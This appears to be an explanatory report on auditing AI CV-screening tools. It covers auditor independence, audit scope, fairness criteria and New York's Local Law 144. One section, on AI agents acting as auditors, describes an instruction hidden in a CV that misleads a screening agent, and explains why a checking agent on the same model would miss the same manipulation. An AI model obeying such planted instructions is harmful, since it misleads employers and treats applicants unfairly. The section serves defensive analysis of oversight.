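A firm that helped the vendor design its bias test last spring would be reviewing its own work if it audited that test this autumn. Verma and colleagues call combining auditing and consulting a serious conflict of interest. Even a small service, such as cleaning the client's data before the audit, can make it unclear whether the firm is auditing or consulting.

Staff who move between AI companies and their auditors bring friendships and sometimes shares with them. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions and would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit. They accept that a long ban could exclude too many of the few qualified people, and that former employees of a private company may be unable to sell their shares quickly. As a compromise, they would let recent employees do narrow technical work as subcontractors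 to a lead auditor without such ties. Because the lead could be a front for the subcontractor, they suggest making the lead sign the findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

A client can also shop around for a lenient auditor. Standard terms on access, independence and reporting would make this harder, but developers and assessors mostly negotiate confidential contracts case by case. These contracts also set who may publish what, and the public sometimes never learns who the assessor was. An assessor that hopes for access to the developer's next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one.

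The employer should therefore agree in advance that the vendor may correct factual errors in the report but may not veto it. The report should also name whoever paid. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, similarly asks evaluators to signal potential conflicts of interest. Disclosure lets readers give a report less weight, but it doesn't remove the conflict.

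### Alternatives to payment by the auditee

Philanthropists and AI companies currently fund most organisations that assess frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives: payment by insurers, a regulator-run pool, business customers in high-stakes sectors, or an industry-wide levy. They are most interested in insurers and regulators, since an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. But they recommend no particular funding model, because there is little evidence on how well any of them works.

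An insurer's interests only partly match those of job applicants, because discrimination costs the insurer money only when someone brings a claim, and most rejected applicants never find out how the tool ranked them. A regulator's pool would come closest to the Gujarat reform and could also cover discrimination that applicants don't notice, but it needs a budget, probably a new law, and officials who can tell a good auditor from a bad one. Several employers could share the cost of auditing one vendor's tool, though each would be tempted to wait for the others to pay.

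Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the founding members and providing the first money. Pooling the payments would mean that an auditor's fee did not depend on a single developer. But who selects the auditors may matter at least as much as who pays them, because if the companies also made that choice, the auditors would have the whole industry as their client.

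The employer probably can't wait for any of these schemes. To audit the tool, it can choose and pay the auditor itself instead of accepting one the vendor has hired. For an audit of the employer's own shortlisting, the board, not the recruitment department, should hire the auditor.

### When the auditor is an AI agent

Audit teams have begun to use AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, for some of their checks. An audit firm can therefore have no financial ties and still use software that makes the same mistakes as the software under audit. To address this, *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading independence on three scales. The paper uses "substrate" to mean the components a system runs on, including its model, tools, safety filters and hosting.

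| Scale | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal: who controls the auditor | Self-review | Another team in the same reporting line | An outside firm that the auditee pays | An auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access |
| Substrate: what the two systems share | Same model and set-up | Different model version, but shared tools, filters or hosting | Different model family, vendor and tools | No shared learned component, and a separate route to the data |
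| Evidence: who could alter the records unnoticed | The agent, since the record is its own account | The operator or provider, since the record is an ordinary log | Only a provider that fabricates records before signing them | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware that vouches for the records |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores. Even an auditor appointed by a regulator gets 0 if it uses the auditee's model to assess the agent's own account of its work. If the auditor or the auditee won't disclose what its system runs on, the substrate score can't exceed 1. New York City's Local Law 144 has a definition of an independent auditor that covers only what the first scale measures.

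Suppose the vendor turns its tool into an agent that shortlists candidates and sends rejections by itself. The employer's internal auditors use a second agent, built on the same model, to recheck the first agent's decisions using the provider's ordinary logs. This audit scores 1 for principal, 0 for substrate and 1 for evidence, so its grade is 0. If an instruction hidden in a CV misleads the first agent, it will probably mislead the second.

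Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate the effect with a model from reliability engineering. They assume that each agent misses 10% of faults and that 90% of those misses have a cause that affects both agents. Out of 10,000 manipulated CVs, the first agent would miss 1,000. The second agent would miss 900 of these for the same reason and catch about 99 of the other 100. They also assume that an internal team reports 60% of what its agent catches, so it would report about 59 of the 1,000 that the first agent missed, or 5.9%. If the two agents' mistakes were unrelated, the second agent would catch 900 and the team would report 540.

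In this model, adding more agents of the same kind would not help, because they would all miss the same 900. Replacing the internal team with an outside firm raises the assumed reporting rate to 90%, but the result is still only 8.9% if the firm uses the same AI model. An internal team with a substrate score of 3 reaches 51.6%. Ghanem and Al-Bander infer that using a different substrate can help more than using an outside auditor.

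That ranking depends on numbers they chose rather than measured, as they make clear. Under other plausible values, the 5.9% figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The internal team's advantage would disappear if the team reported only about a tenth of what it found, which is possible in a company that punishes bad news. The Gujarat results also make 90% seem high for an outside auditor whom the auditee pays. The fixed block of 900 is also an assumption. Some faults may just be hard for any reviewer to spot, in which case each extra agent would still help a little.

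The qualitative warning is better supported than the figures. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a test in which nine AI judges from seven model families gave only about as much information as two independent judges would, so using a different vendor's model reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it. A person who repeats a check by hand shares none of the agent's components. For a small employer, the cheapest remedy may be to have an auditor read a random sample of the CVs.

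Readers should look at all three scores, because audits with an overall grade of 1 range from 0% to 51.6% in the model's worst case. None of the scores shows whether the auditor asked the right question.

### Finding people with the right skills

Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners and experts, who broadly agreed that AI assurance takes technical knowledge, familiarity with law and policy, and experience of risk management. The interviewees thought one person was unlikely to have all three in depth, and preferred a team of specialists to a group of generalists.

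Auditing a CV-screening tool takes several kinds of expertise. A statistician can tell whether a gap between two selection rates is larger than chance would produce, and an employment lawyer knows which groups the law protects. Somebody with assurance training has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough to sign an opinion. A recruiter who knows how people use the scores in practice would also help.

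Such teams are hard to assemble. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that smaller firms in particular struggle to attract and keep qualified staff. Firms rely on in-house training because relevant courses are expensive and often of little practical use to auditors.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that specialist firms work together under a lead auditor who is responsible for the whole audit, as a practitioner who uses outside experts is under ISAE 3000. This arrangement can fail when an issue involves more than one specialism. For example, the statistician may assume that the lawyer has checked the definition of "selected", while the lawyer considers it a statistical matter.

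### The case for and against accrediting auditors

Certification usually recognises a person's competence, while accreditation recognises that an organisation is fit to do assurance work. One reason for having them is that buyers can't easily judge an auditor's skill. The UK government counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market and said the quality of their services was unclear.

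Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme with several tiers, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. This body could inspect audits, have another auditor repeat them, and withdraw accreditation. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* adds public registers, complaints procedures and published disciplinary decisions. These powers are probably the strongest argument for accreditation. The problem in Gujarat was false reporting, which the threat of losing a licence is better suited to preventing than an exam that tests what auditors know.

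The main objection to accrediting auditors is that nobody has settled what they should be able to do. The practitioners in Groves and colleagues' study agreed on the purpose of AI assurance but described no coherent set of activities. Nearly all of them favoured some form of certification or accreditation, yet many thought their own organisation was best placed to run it. Experienced auditors may not bother to get certified, so a certificate could come to suggest inexperience. Certificates could also become outdated quickly. One interviewee described the methods for evaluating agents as "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models.

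The interviewees expected regulation and market demand to contribute most to making auditing a profession. One wanted mandatory annual audits starting in 2027. Another feared that demanding rules would let the four largest accounting firms dominate the market, and thought this had largely happened under the EU's Digital Services Act. These predictions come from only fifteen people, many with a commercial stake in the outcome, and Groves and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is partial.

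The UK government compared three options: certifying individuals, certifying the processes auditors use, and accrediting firms. It judged the market too immature for the last two. Certifying a process might imply a consensus that doesn't exist, and the cost could shut out small firms. Accreditation has few standards to build on, although the national accreditation service is piloting it for bodies that certify AI management systems.

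The government chose to start with individuals, and that work is still preparatory. In June 2026, BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* announced a group of professional, standards and research bodies that will spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a study of the information auditors need.

The government is probably right that a general licence for AI auditors would be premature, but accreditation for a narrow task looks feasible sooner. For example, an accreditor could check whether a firm calculates selection rates correctly under a published method, because another auditor can repeat the calculation.

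Until such schemes exist, the employer has to vet auditors itself. It can ask each auditor for a past report, the names and qualifications of the team, the share of its income that comes from the vendor, and the model its testing software runs on.

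## Setting the scope: model, system or organisation

Once the employer knows who will rely on the audit, somebody has to decide what the auditor will examine. "The CV-screening tool" could mean the language model alone, or the application, which is the model together with the vendor's instructions, scoring scale and interface. A wider audit would include the setting, meaning the employer's cut-off score and what its recruiters do with the results. The widest would cover an organisation behind the tool, including its policies, staff and incentives.

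A finding about one of these units may not hold for the next. Even if the model scores men's and women's CVs alike, the vendor may still instruct it to reward unbroken employment, which would count against people who took time off to raise children. And if the vendor's application scores everyone sensibly, a recruiter can still pass over high-scoring candidates with foreign names.

The right unit to audit can be larger than any one company. According to *Data Patching* (2026), the conditions that make an audit workable are easier to meet for one bounded system, but some researchers have begun to audit pathways that cross several institutions. If many employers license the same tool, a quirk in it could lead all of them to deny the same applicant an interview, and an auditor could not detect this from any single employer's records.

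### Testing the technology or examining the process

Mökander divides AI audits into two kinds. In a technology-oriented audit, the auditor varies the inputs to a system and studies the outputs. In a process-oriented audit, the auditor assesses how well a company governs the building, testing and monitoring of its systems. An audit for ISO/IEC 42001 certification is process-oriented.

Technology-oriented tests are well suited to finding discrimination, and an outsider can often run them without the company's cooperation. Testing the tool with pairs of CVs that differ only in a career break would show whether it penalises the break, but not why. A process-oriented auditor might discover that the vendor's test set contained no CVs with breaks, or that an engineer reported the problem and nobody had the job of fixing it. But an auditor who reads only procedures may never learn that the penalty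 exists.

Mökander argues that auditors should build input-output tests into broader process audits, and observes that researchers who work on one kind seldom talk to those who work on the other. His advice suits the vendor, which controls both its application and its procedures. The employer can test the application and examine its own recruiters' habits, but is unlikely to be able to inspect how the developer trains the model.

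### Three layers for language models

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to combine the two approaches. One company trains a language model and many others adapt it, so an auditor of the model can't foresee all its uses, while an auditor of one application may know little about how the developer trained the model. The paper therefore proposed audits at three levels.

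"Auditing large language models: a three-layered approach" distinguishes governance, model and application audits. A governance audit covers the company that develops the model. The auditor reviews its management structures, documents how it built the model, and maps who is responsible for what. A model audit takes place after initial training but before anyone adapts the model to a particular use. The auditor tests the model's general characteristics, and the paper suggests performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, information security and truthfulness. An application audit covers a product built on the model. The auditor checks that the product's purpose is legal and fits the model's intended uses, then studies its effects on people before and after release.

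The audits at each level are meant to inform the others. If the model auditor reports that the model handles unfamiliar inputs badly, the application auditor checks whether the CV vendor allowed for this weakness. Records of what happens to applicants go back to the developer, and the governance auditor checks that the developer has some way of acting on them. The EU AI Act also treats models and systems separately, and a later section covers its rules for each.

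This scheme addresses discrimination mainly at the application level, because what counts as unjust discrimination depends on the context and the jurisdiction. That seems right for hiring. A model audit could reveal biased training data, but it could not show the board whether last year's shortlists were lawful. Mökander and colleagues also warn that a strong score on TruthfulQA, a general test of 817 questions on subjects such as healthcare and politics, doesn't imply that a model will be truthful in a specialised field.

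The scheme fits the CV-screening case less well in its choice of which companies to audit. Mökander and colleagues would make governance and model audits compulsory for developers but use application audits more selectively. They leave out governance audits of the firms that build on a model, because auditing so many firms would be impractical. Nobody would then examine how the vendor or the employer is run, although their decisions probably affect applicants more directly than the developer's do. The case for governance audits of developers also assumes that only a limited number of actors can train and distribute such models, as *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (2024), a later version of the scheme, acknowledges.

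### How auditors treat the connections between parts

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX 8 airliner killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Davis and colleagues attribute the crashes largely to failures of system integration, the way components and people work together. Updated control software went into service without adequate review, and pilots lacked training to counter its errors.

Davis and colleagues wanted to know whether AI auditors look for faults of this kind. In a review published in August 2026, they screened 4,259 documents and included 58 that treated integration as a central part of an audit. Of these, 65.5% proposed an audit approach and did not apply an existing one. About 12% concerned hiring. The team identified three sites where integration happens:

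| Integration site | Example from healthcare | Equivalent in CV screening |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-component: parts of one AI system | Formatting errors creep in as patient records pass to a diagnostic model | Software that extracts text from CVs drops the dates of employment |
| System-environment: one AI system and its surroundings | Physicians use a system's recommendations to decide which patients to treat first | Recruiters use the scores to decide whom to call |
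| Multi-system: two or more AI systems | A language model summarises patient records for a separate risk model | A language model summarises CVs for a separate ranking system |

Auditors covered multi-system sites least well. Fewer than 30% of the documents dealt with general-purpose, generative or multimodal AI, and those that did usually assessed model risks and deployment risks separately. Developers and the companies that build on their models rarely worked together to trace the whole chain. An auditor of the CV-screening tool therefore has few examples to follow at the boundary between the developer's responsibility and the vendor's.

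Davis and colleagues compared the documents with three conditions that aerospace audits normally meet. The auditors are external and independent, they follow a standard or certification framework, and they test for faults at the level where the faults arise. Most of the AI audits failed the conditions on independence and standards. Fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard, and together they contained more than 28 audit approaches aimed at 33 qualities.

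The review counts the condition on testing as met because the team had selected only documents that covered more than the model. This may be too generous, because the team also reports that many documents treat a model's accuracy as the performance of the whole system. In one example, researchers said they were auditing systems that classify melanoma, a skin cancer, but measured only properties of the models, such as sensitivity (the share of real cases a model detects).

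The figures describe published literature better than commercial practice, because the team searched mostly academic databases, in November 2024, and excluded standards from ISO and the engineering body IEEE. It is also a little unfair to fault a proposal that nobody has carried out yet for lacking an independent auditor. The review does show that researchers had not agreed on how to audit an AI system as a whole.

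### Abstraction errors

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating an auditor's sound finding about one component as a finding about the whole, such as presenting a model's accuracy as a system's performance. They describe four ways this can happen at frontier developers, all of which have equivalents in CV screening.

"Portfolio blindness" means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and overlooking a riskier one. Something close to this happened with HireVue, which sells hiring software. *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), by the consultancy ORCAA, covers HireVue's pre-built assessments for early-career and campus hires. According to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, ORCAA examined only the documentation of one assessment and did not analyse HireVue's data or test its models. The audit did not cover the types of model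 most likely to produce biased results, and its text noted that it was not representative. HireVue (2021) nevertheless called the assessment "a representative use case" in its press release and quoted the conclusion that its "assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". In Brookings' view, this misrepresented the audit.

"Configuration drift" occurs when the system in use no longer matches the one the auditor tested. Developers can change a filter, an instruction or a connected tool but keep the same model. If the CV vendor lets each employer edit the scoring instructions, test results for the default instructions may not apply to any employer's tool.

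A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. Suppose the software that extracts text from CVs writes the day before the month, but the scoring software reads the month first. Each passes its own test, but together they produce employment gaps that the applicant never had. Judging a system by its model can also overstate the risk, because strong controls can keep the system low-risk even when the model has worrying capabilities.

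Security audits are prone to a "boundary mismatch", in which a company protects its public product well but not its internal assets. For example, recruiters might log in to the CV tool through a secure page while the vendor keeps copies of applicants' CVs on a test server with a shared password.

### Should the auditor examine the whole company?

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors of frontier developers should treat the company as the most important unit to audit. They propose that the lead auditor examine the company's models and systems, computing hardware and governance, and combine the results into one judgement about risk.

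The best argument for auditing the whole organisation is that a developer may run models the public never sees, such as research models, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than its public product. These models can cause harm even if they are never released. For example, a thief could copy a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and run it without the developer's safeguards. An auditor who tests only public products would not know that these models exist. Hardware records can help reveal them, because a large training run uses computing power that the company should be able to account for. Interviews about how staff make decisions help the auditor judge how far to trust the company's documents.

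Cost is an obvious objection. At the most basic level that Brundage and colleagues propose, an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one system. The next level covers company practices more broadly and takes at least months. At the level above that, a lead auditor works with many subcontractors for several years, which they do not yet consider feasible. If audits are voluntary, careful companies take on an expense that their less careful competitors avoid.

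Vagueness is a more serious problem. An auditor can calculate women's selection rate, but no comparable calculation exists for a company's overall risk. Auditors might disagree about whether strong product controls make up for a poor safety culture, with no agreed way to settle it. Brundage and colleagues accept that researchers still need to develop a framework for combining such evidence, perhaps a structured argument they call an "organizational safety and security case". Until one exists, an auditor working under ISAE 3000 may be unable to show that the subject matter can be measured consistently. Brundage and colleagues' whole-company audit covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as emotional dependence on AI, but it excludes slower changes such as people losing skills they no longer practise.

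Companies also have reason to worry about confidentiality. Unreleased models and security plans are among their most sensitive information, and an auditor who holds copies becomes another target for thieves. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material only on the company's premises, to a few members of the audit team. They also suggest giving the full report to the board and publishing only a summary. This would protect secrets, but outsiders would have to take the auditor's word on some of the most important findings.

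The case for auditing the whole company is strong when the company makes a claim about itself, such as that it manages dangerous capabilities responsibly, but much weaker when a buyer asks about one product. The employer's board, for example, needs to know which parts of its own hiring process the auditor left out, but not how the developer allocates its chips. Brundage and colleagues limit their proposal to companies that develop frontier AI, and they accept that individual audits may focus on one part so long as the auditor relates the conclusion to the wider company.

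### Writing a scope statement

A scope statement, in the audit plan and later in the report, defines what the audit's conclusion covers. Current reports describe some parts of scope more fully than others. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rated 20 evaluation reports on frontier AI from 0 to 2 for how fully they covered various topics. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators tested, but only 0.56 on the assumptions behind the tests, meaning what had to be true for the results to matter in practice.

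An audit of pymetrics shows how an explicit scope helps readers see what a finding covers. The company sells software that predicts which applicants will do well in a job from how they play a set of games. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) limited their audit to five questions about the company's fairness claims. They examined only the tests that pymetrics runs before it releases a model, which are supposed to ensure that every model meets the four-fifths rule. Those tests typically use data from more than 10,000 past players, not from the people who later apply for the job. The company also checks results for real applicants, but the audit didn't cover those checks. The audit's favourable finding therefore supports the claim that pymetrics tests its models as promised, but doesn't show that any employer's shortlist was balanced.

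To write a scope statement, the drafter should begin with the decision that the report's users face, then set out the following:

1. The version: the exact release of the application and the model, since a product name can cover many releases.
2. The configuration: the instructions, scoring scale, cut-off, filters and connected tools as they run in live use.
3. The use: which jobs the tool screens for, what recruiters do with the scores, and what counts as being selected.
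4. The population: whose CVs are in the audit, including any that the software failed to read.
5. The period: the dates that the records cover and the dates of any new tests.
6. The risks included, described as harms to particular people.
7. The risks excluded, with a reason for each.

Before the work starts, the drafter should also ask what a hurried reader would conclude from a favourable result. If that conclusion goes beyond the seven items, the statement should say so. Staufer and colleagues recommend adding obsolescence criteria, the changes that would make the findings outdated.

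For the CV-screening tool, a statement for the employer's board might read:

> This audit covers releases 4.1 and 4.2 of the vendor's application, with the language model, instructions and cut-off score that the employer used in live recruitment. It covers every vacancy from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026 and all 10,000 applicants, including those whose CVs the application could not read. An applicant counts as selected if a recruiter contacted them. The auditor will compare selection rates for men and women, and will test whether the application penalises career breaks or foreign qualifications. The audit excludes ethnicity, age and disability, because the employer holds too little data on them. It excludes the accuracy of the rankings, because nobody knows how rejected applicants would have performed. It also excludes information security and model training, because the board did not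 ask about them. A favourable result will not show that the application finds the best candidates or that it would treat applicants fairly at another company.

Suppose recruiters contacted 1,500 of the 5,000 men who applied and 1,050 of the 5,000 women. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, and their ratio is 0.70, which fails the four-fifths rule. The vendor wants to advertise the audit, so it proposes limiting the scope to office jobs, which it describes as the tool's core use. For these jobs, recruiters contacted 500 of 2,000 men and 460 of 2,000 women. The tool now passes with a ratio of 0.92, although the ratio for the excluded jobs is 0.59.

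The vendor can remove other ways to fail the audit and give a respectable reason for each. It can propose auditing only release 4.2, because 4.1 is no longer on sale. It can argue that testing the default cut-off score is fairer, because the employer chose its own, and that unreadable CVs should be excluded as the applicants' mistake. It can propose defining "selected" as scoring above the cut-off, because it does not control recruiters. It can also argue that the tests for career breaks and foreign qualifications can wait until next year, because they go beyond the four-fifths rule.

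If the tool still passes, the auditor can truthfully report that release 4.2, in its default configuration, met the four-fifths rule for men and women who applied for office jobs with readable CVs. The vendor can then advertise the tool as "independently audited for bias". Jin and colleagues use the term "audit washing" for an audit that lends credibility to an inadequate system.

The employer may have good reasons to choose a narrow scope, but here the vendor narrowed it after seeing which results were bad. To prevent this, the employer should settle the scope before anyone calculates the rates. After that, the auditor should be free to widen it if a new problem turns up, but the vendor should not be able to narrow it. If a full year's records would cost too much to examine, the auditor can take a random sample from each type of job, much as Brookings recommends for vendors with many models.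 The report should also state the share of applicants outside the scope next to its conclusion. Limiting the scope to office jobs would by itself exclude 60% of applicants.

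## Turning requirements into criteria that can be tested

The auditor of the CV-screening tool now knows which applicants, releases and risks to examine, but still needs something to judge them against. The board member wants to know whether the tool is fair, and the vendor promises in its brochure that it is. An auditor can't test "fair" until somebody decides what would count as failing. Under ISAE 3000, the accountants' general assurance standard, suitable criteria have five characteristics:

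| Characteristic | What it requires | A criterion for the hiring tool that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | The result helps the intended users make their decision | How fast the tool scores a CV, when the board is worried about discrimination |
| Complete | The criteria omit nothing that could reasonably affect that decision | Average scores for men and women that ignore CVs the tool couldn't read |
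| Reliable | Different auditors would reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances | "Men and women receive broadly similar scores" |
| Neutral | The criteria don't push the result in one direction | Selection rates only for the jobs where the vendor expects to do well |
| Understandable | The intended users can understand the result | A technical measure of error rates that the board receives without explanation |

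These characteristics can conflict. A single ratio of women's to men's selection rates is easy to understand, and two auditors would probably calculate it the same way, but it leaves out job types, qualifications and age groups. Adding them makes the criteria more complete but the result harder for a board to understand. The standard leaves the balance to the auditor's professional judgement.

The auditor's task also depends on where the criteria come from. The auditor can presume that established criteria, meaning those from a law or a recognised expert body, are suitable. If the criteria were written for one engagement, the auditor must check all five characteristics and warn readers of the report that the results may not suit any other purpose. The auditor may also ask the intended users to acknowledge that the criteria suit their purpose. The presumption saves work but doesn't guarantee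 that established criteria are good, as a New York hiring law and a US standard for DNA software both show.

### From "fair" to a number

The employer could reach a testable criterion by making its wording more exact in stages:

1. The tool is fair.
2. The tool is fair to men and women.
3. Men and women who apply have similar chances of getting through.
4. Recruiters contact similar shares of the men and the women who apply.
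5. Between 1 October 2025 and 30 September 2026, the share of women whom recruiters contacted was at least 80% of the share of men, counting everyone who applied.

Only the last version is precise enough for two auditors with the same records to agree on whether the employer met it. Each stage required a choice, and most of these choices are value judgements.

For the second version, the employer chose men and women as the groups to compare, partly because it has little data on ethnicity, age or disability. A tool could therefore meet the criterion and still reject most applicants over 50.

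The third version specifies what fairness means, which is probably the most contentious choice. In the audit period, recruiters contacted 1,500 of the 5,000 men (30%) and 1,050 of the 5,000 women (21%). Suppose that 2,000 of the men and 1,400 of the women had the qualifications in the job advertisements, and that recruiters contacted only qualified applicants. They then contacted 75% of both the qualified men and the qualified women. On the same data, the employer fails a criterion that requires similar contact rates for all men and women who applied, but passes one that requires equal rates for those who were qualified. It could not easily have met both, because matching the men's 30% rate would have meant contacting 1,500 women, 100 more than were qualified.

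People who think the advertised qualifications are a reasonable test of ability will prefer to compare qualified applicants. Others may distrust those qualifications. If the advertisements asked for ten years of unbroken experience, for example, anyone who compared only qualified applicants would be taking for granted a requirement that excluded many women. An auditor can calculate both figures but has no special authority to decide which kind of fairness the employer owes its applicants.

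The fourth version defines success as contact from a recruiter, as the scope statement does. The fifth adds a time period, a way of comparing the rates and a pass mark. Even using a ratio affects the verdict. If recruiters contacted 2% of men and 1% of women, the ratio of the contact rates would be 0.50, which suggests a large disparity. The ratio of the rejection rates, 98% and 99%, would be almost 1.

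The pass mark sets how large a gap the employer will accept. If recruiters contact 30% of men, a pass mark of 0.80 lets the rate for women fall to 24%. With 5,000 applicants of each sex, recruiters could then contact 300 fewer women than men. A pass mark of 0.90 would allow a gap of 150. No calculation can show which gap is acceptable, so the board should decide that itself before it sees the results. It should also record its reasons so that readers who disagree can see which choice to dispute.

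### How New York City measures bias

Legislators can make some of these choices for everyone. New York City's Local Law 144 bars an employer from using an automated employment decision tool in the city unless the tool has had a bias audit and the employer has given the required notices, according to the *DCWP AEDT FAQ* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department has enforced the law since July 2023.

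The law uses two figures. A group's selection rate is the share of its members whom the tool moves forward in hiring. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group. If the tool moves forward 50 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women, the selection rates are 25% and 20%, so the impact ratio is 1 for men and 20% ÷ 25% = 0.80 for women. If the tool moved forward one fewer woman, the ratio for women would be 0.78, although in a group this small a difference of one could easily be chance.

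A ratio of 0.80 just satisfies the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that the employer must publish a summary of the figures but may keep using the tool whatever they are. Other discrimination laws still apply.

An audit criterion can specify how to measure something without setting a pass mark. Accounting rules, for example, specify how to measure a company's profit but not how much profit is enough. The auditor checks the measurement, and investors draw their own conclusions. Similarly, an auditor can confirm that an impact ratio was calculated according to the city's rules and leave applicants to decide whether to apply. But this works only if the people relying on the figures can find and understand them, and if the measure reflects how employers use the tool.

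The city's measure can fail to do that when the tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. The auditor then reports a scoring rate, the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply and 100 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1 for both. If recruiters read only the 40 highest-scoring CVs, and 30 of those come from men, the tool has in effect moved forward 15% of the men and 5% of the women, a ratio of 0.33 for women. The published ratio of 1 would be correctly calculated but would hide this disparity.

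The definition of the impact ratio also leaves room for interpretation. Auditors may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Suppose a tool selects 25% of White applicants, 20% of Black applicants and two of only five Native Hawaiian applicants (40%). If the auditor compares every group with the most-selected one, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.50. If the auditor leaves out the Native Hawaiian applicants because the group is so small, the ratio is 0.80. Under the law's definition no ratio can exceed 1, but Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits they examined, mostly because auditors differed over which groups could serve as the comparison.

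### What employers published

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether a job applicant could find the required documents. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tool, and only 11 employers had published both. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the results may not hold for other parts of the job market.

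The missing reports do not prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders can't tell whether a missing report means a violation, an exemption or no tool at all. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

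Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but there are reasons to doubt that these reports are a fair sample. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A low ratio could become evidence in a discrimination case, which may cost an employer far more than the law's penalty of up to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues' data are consistent with employers withholding bad results for this reason, but don't prove it.

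Gerchick and colleagues later assembled a larger set of 116 audits, published up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier count, because each audit contains many ratios and only one has to be low for the audit to be included in the 53%. Every low ratio came from a comparison by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. The employer in the CV-screening case plans to compare only men and women, so it could miss the kind of disparity that turned up most often in New York.

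Missing data make the published ratios even less certain. In 83% of the audits, the tool had assessed some applicants whose race or sex was not recorded. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates each group could have had if all the unidentified applicants belonged to it. If a group had *n* known members, of whom *s* were selected, and *x* applicants are unidentified, the group's true rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

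In the example with 40 of 200 women, suppose that 20 more applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women, the selection rate for women could be from 18% (40/220), if none of the 20 were selected, to 27% (60/220), if all were. With the men's rate still at 25%, the ratio could be as low as 0.73 or as high as 1.09. Across the audits that disclosed how many applicants were unidentified, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this kind of assumption, which the team accepts is extreme. If the unidentified applicants resembled the identified ones, the share of ratios below 0.8 would be 28%. A criterion therefore needs a rule for missing data as well as a formula.

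Some audits contained almost no information about the tool. The law allows "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, and random scores tend to produce similar rates for every group, however biased the tool is. One auditor reported that tools had "passed" even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and the team found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

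### Enforcement since 2025

The city was slow to challenge any of this. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential instances at the same companies. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department's reviewers had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

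The department found one violation and the Comptroller found 17 potential ones, probably more because of how carefully the department looked than because of how the law is worded. Exact criteria do little good if nobody applies them. But the wording also matters, since the Comptroller's 17 violations are only potential because the law leaves so much for employers to decide.

The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including better routing of complaints, written procedures and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* advises employers to expect stronger and more structured enforcement. DCI carries out these bias audits, so it benefits if employers take that advice. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the department had a new commissioner,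 more money and staff, and a research and analytics division. It lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that a federal memo of June 2026 argued that enforcement against disparate impact contradicts Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination. The four-fifths rule comes from federal guidelines on disparate impact, so federal agencies may now give it less weight. An employer can still adopt 0.80 as its own pass mark, but it should be able to defend the number without relying on those guidelines.

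### A standard that existing practice already met

The forensic standard that Jin and colleagues studied specifies much less than Local Law 144, which at least specifies a calculation. Courts have relied on the standard in criminal cases.

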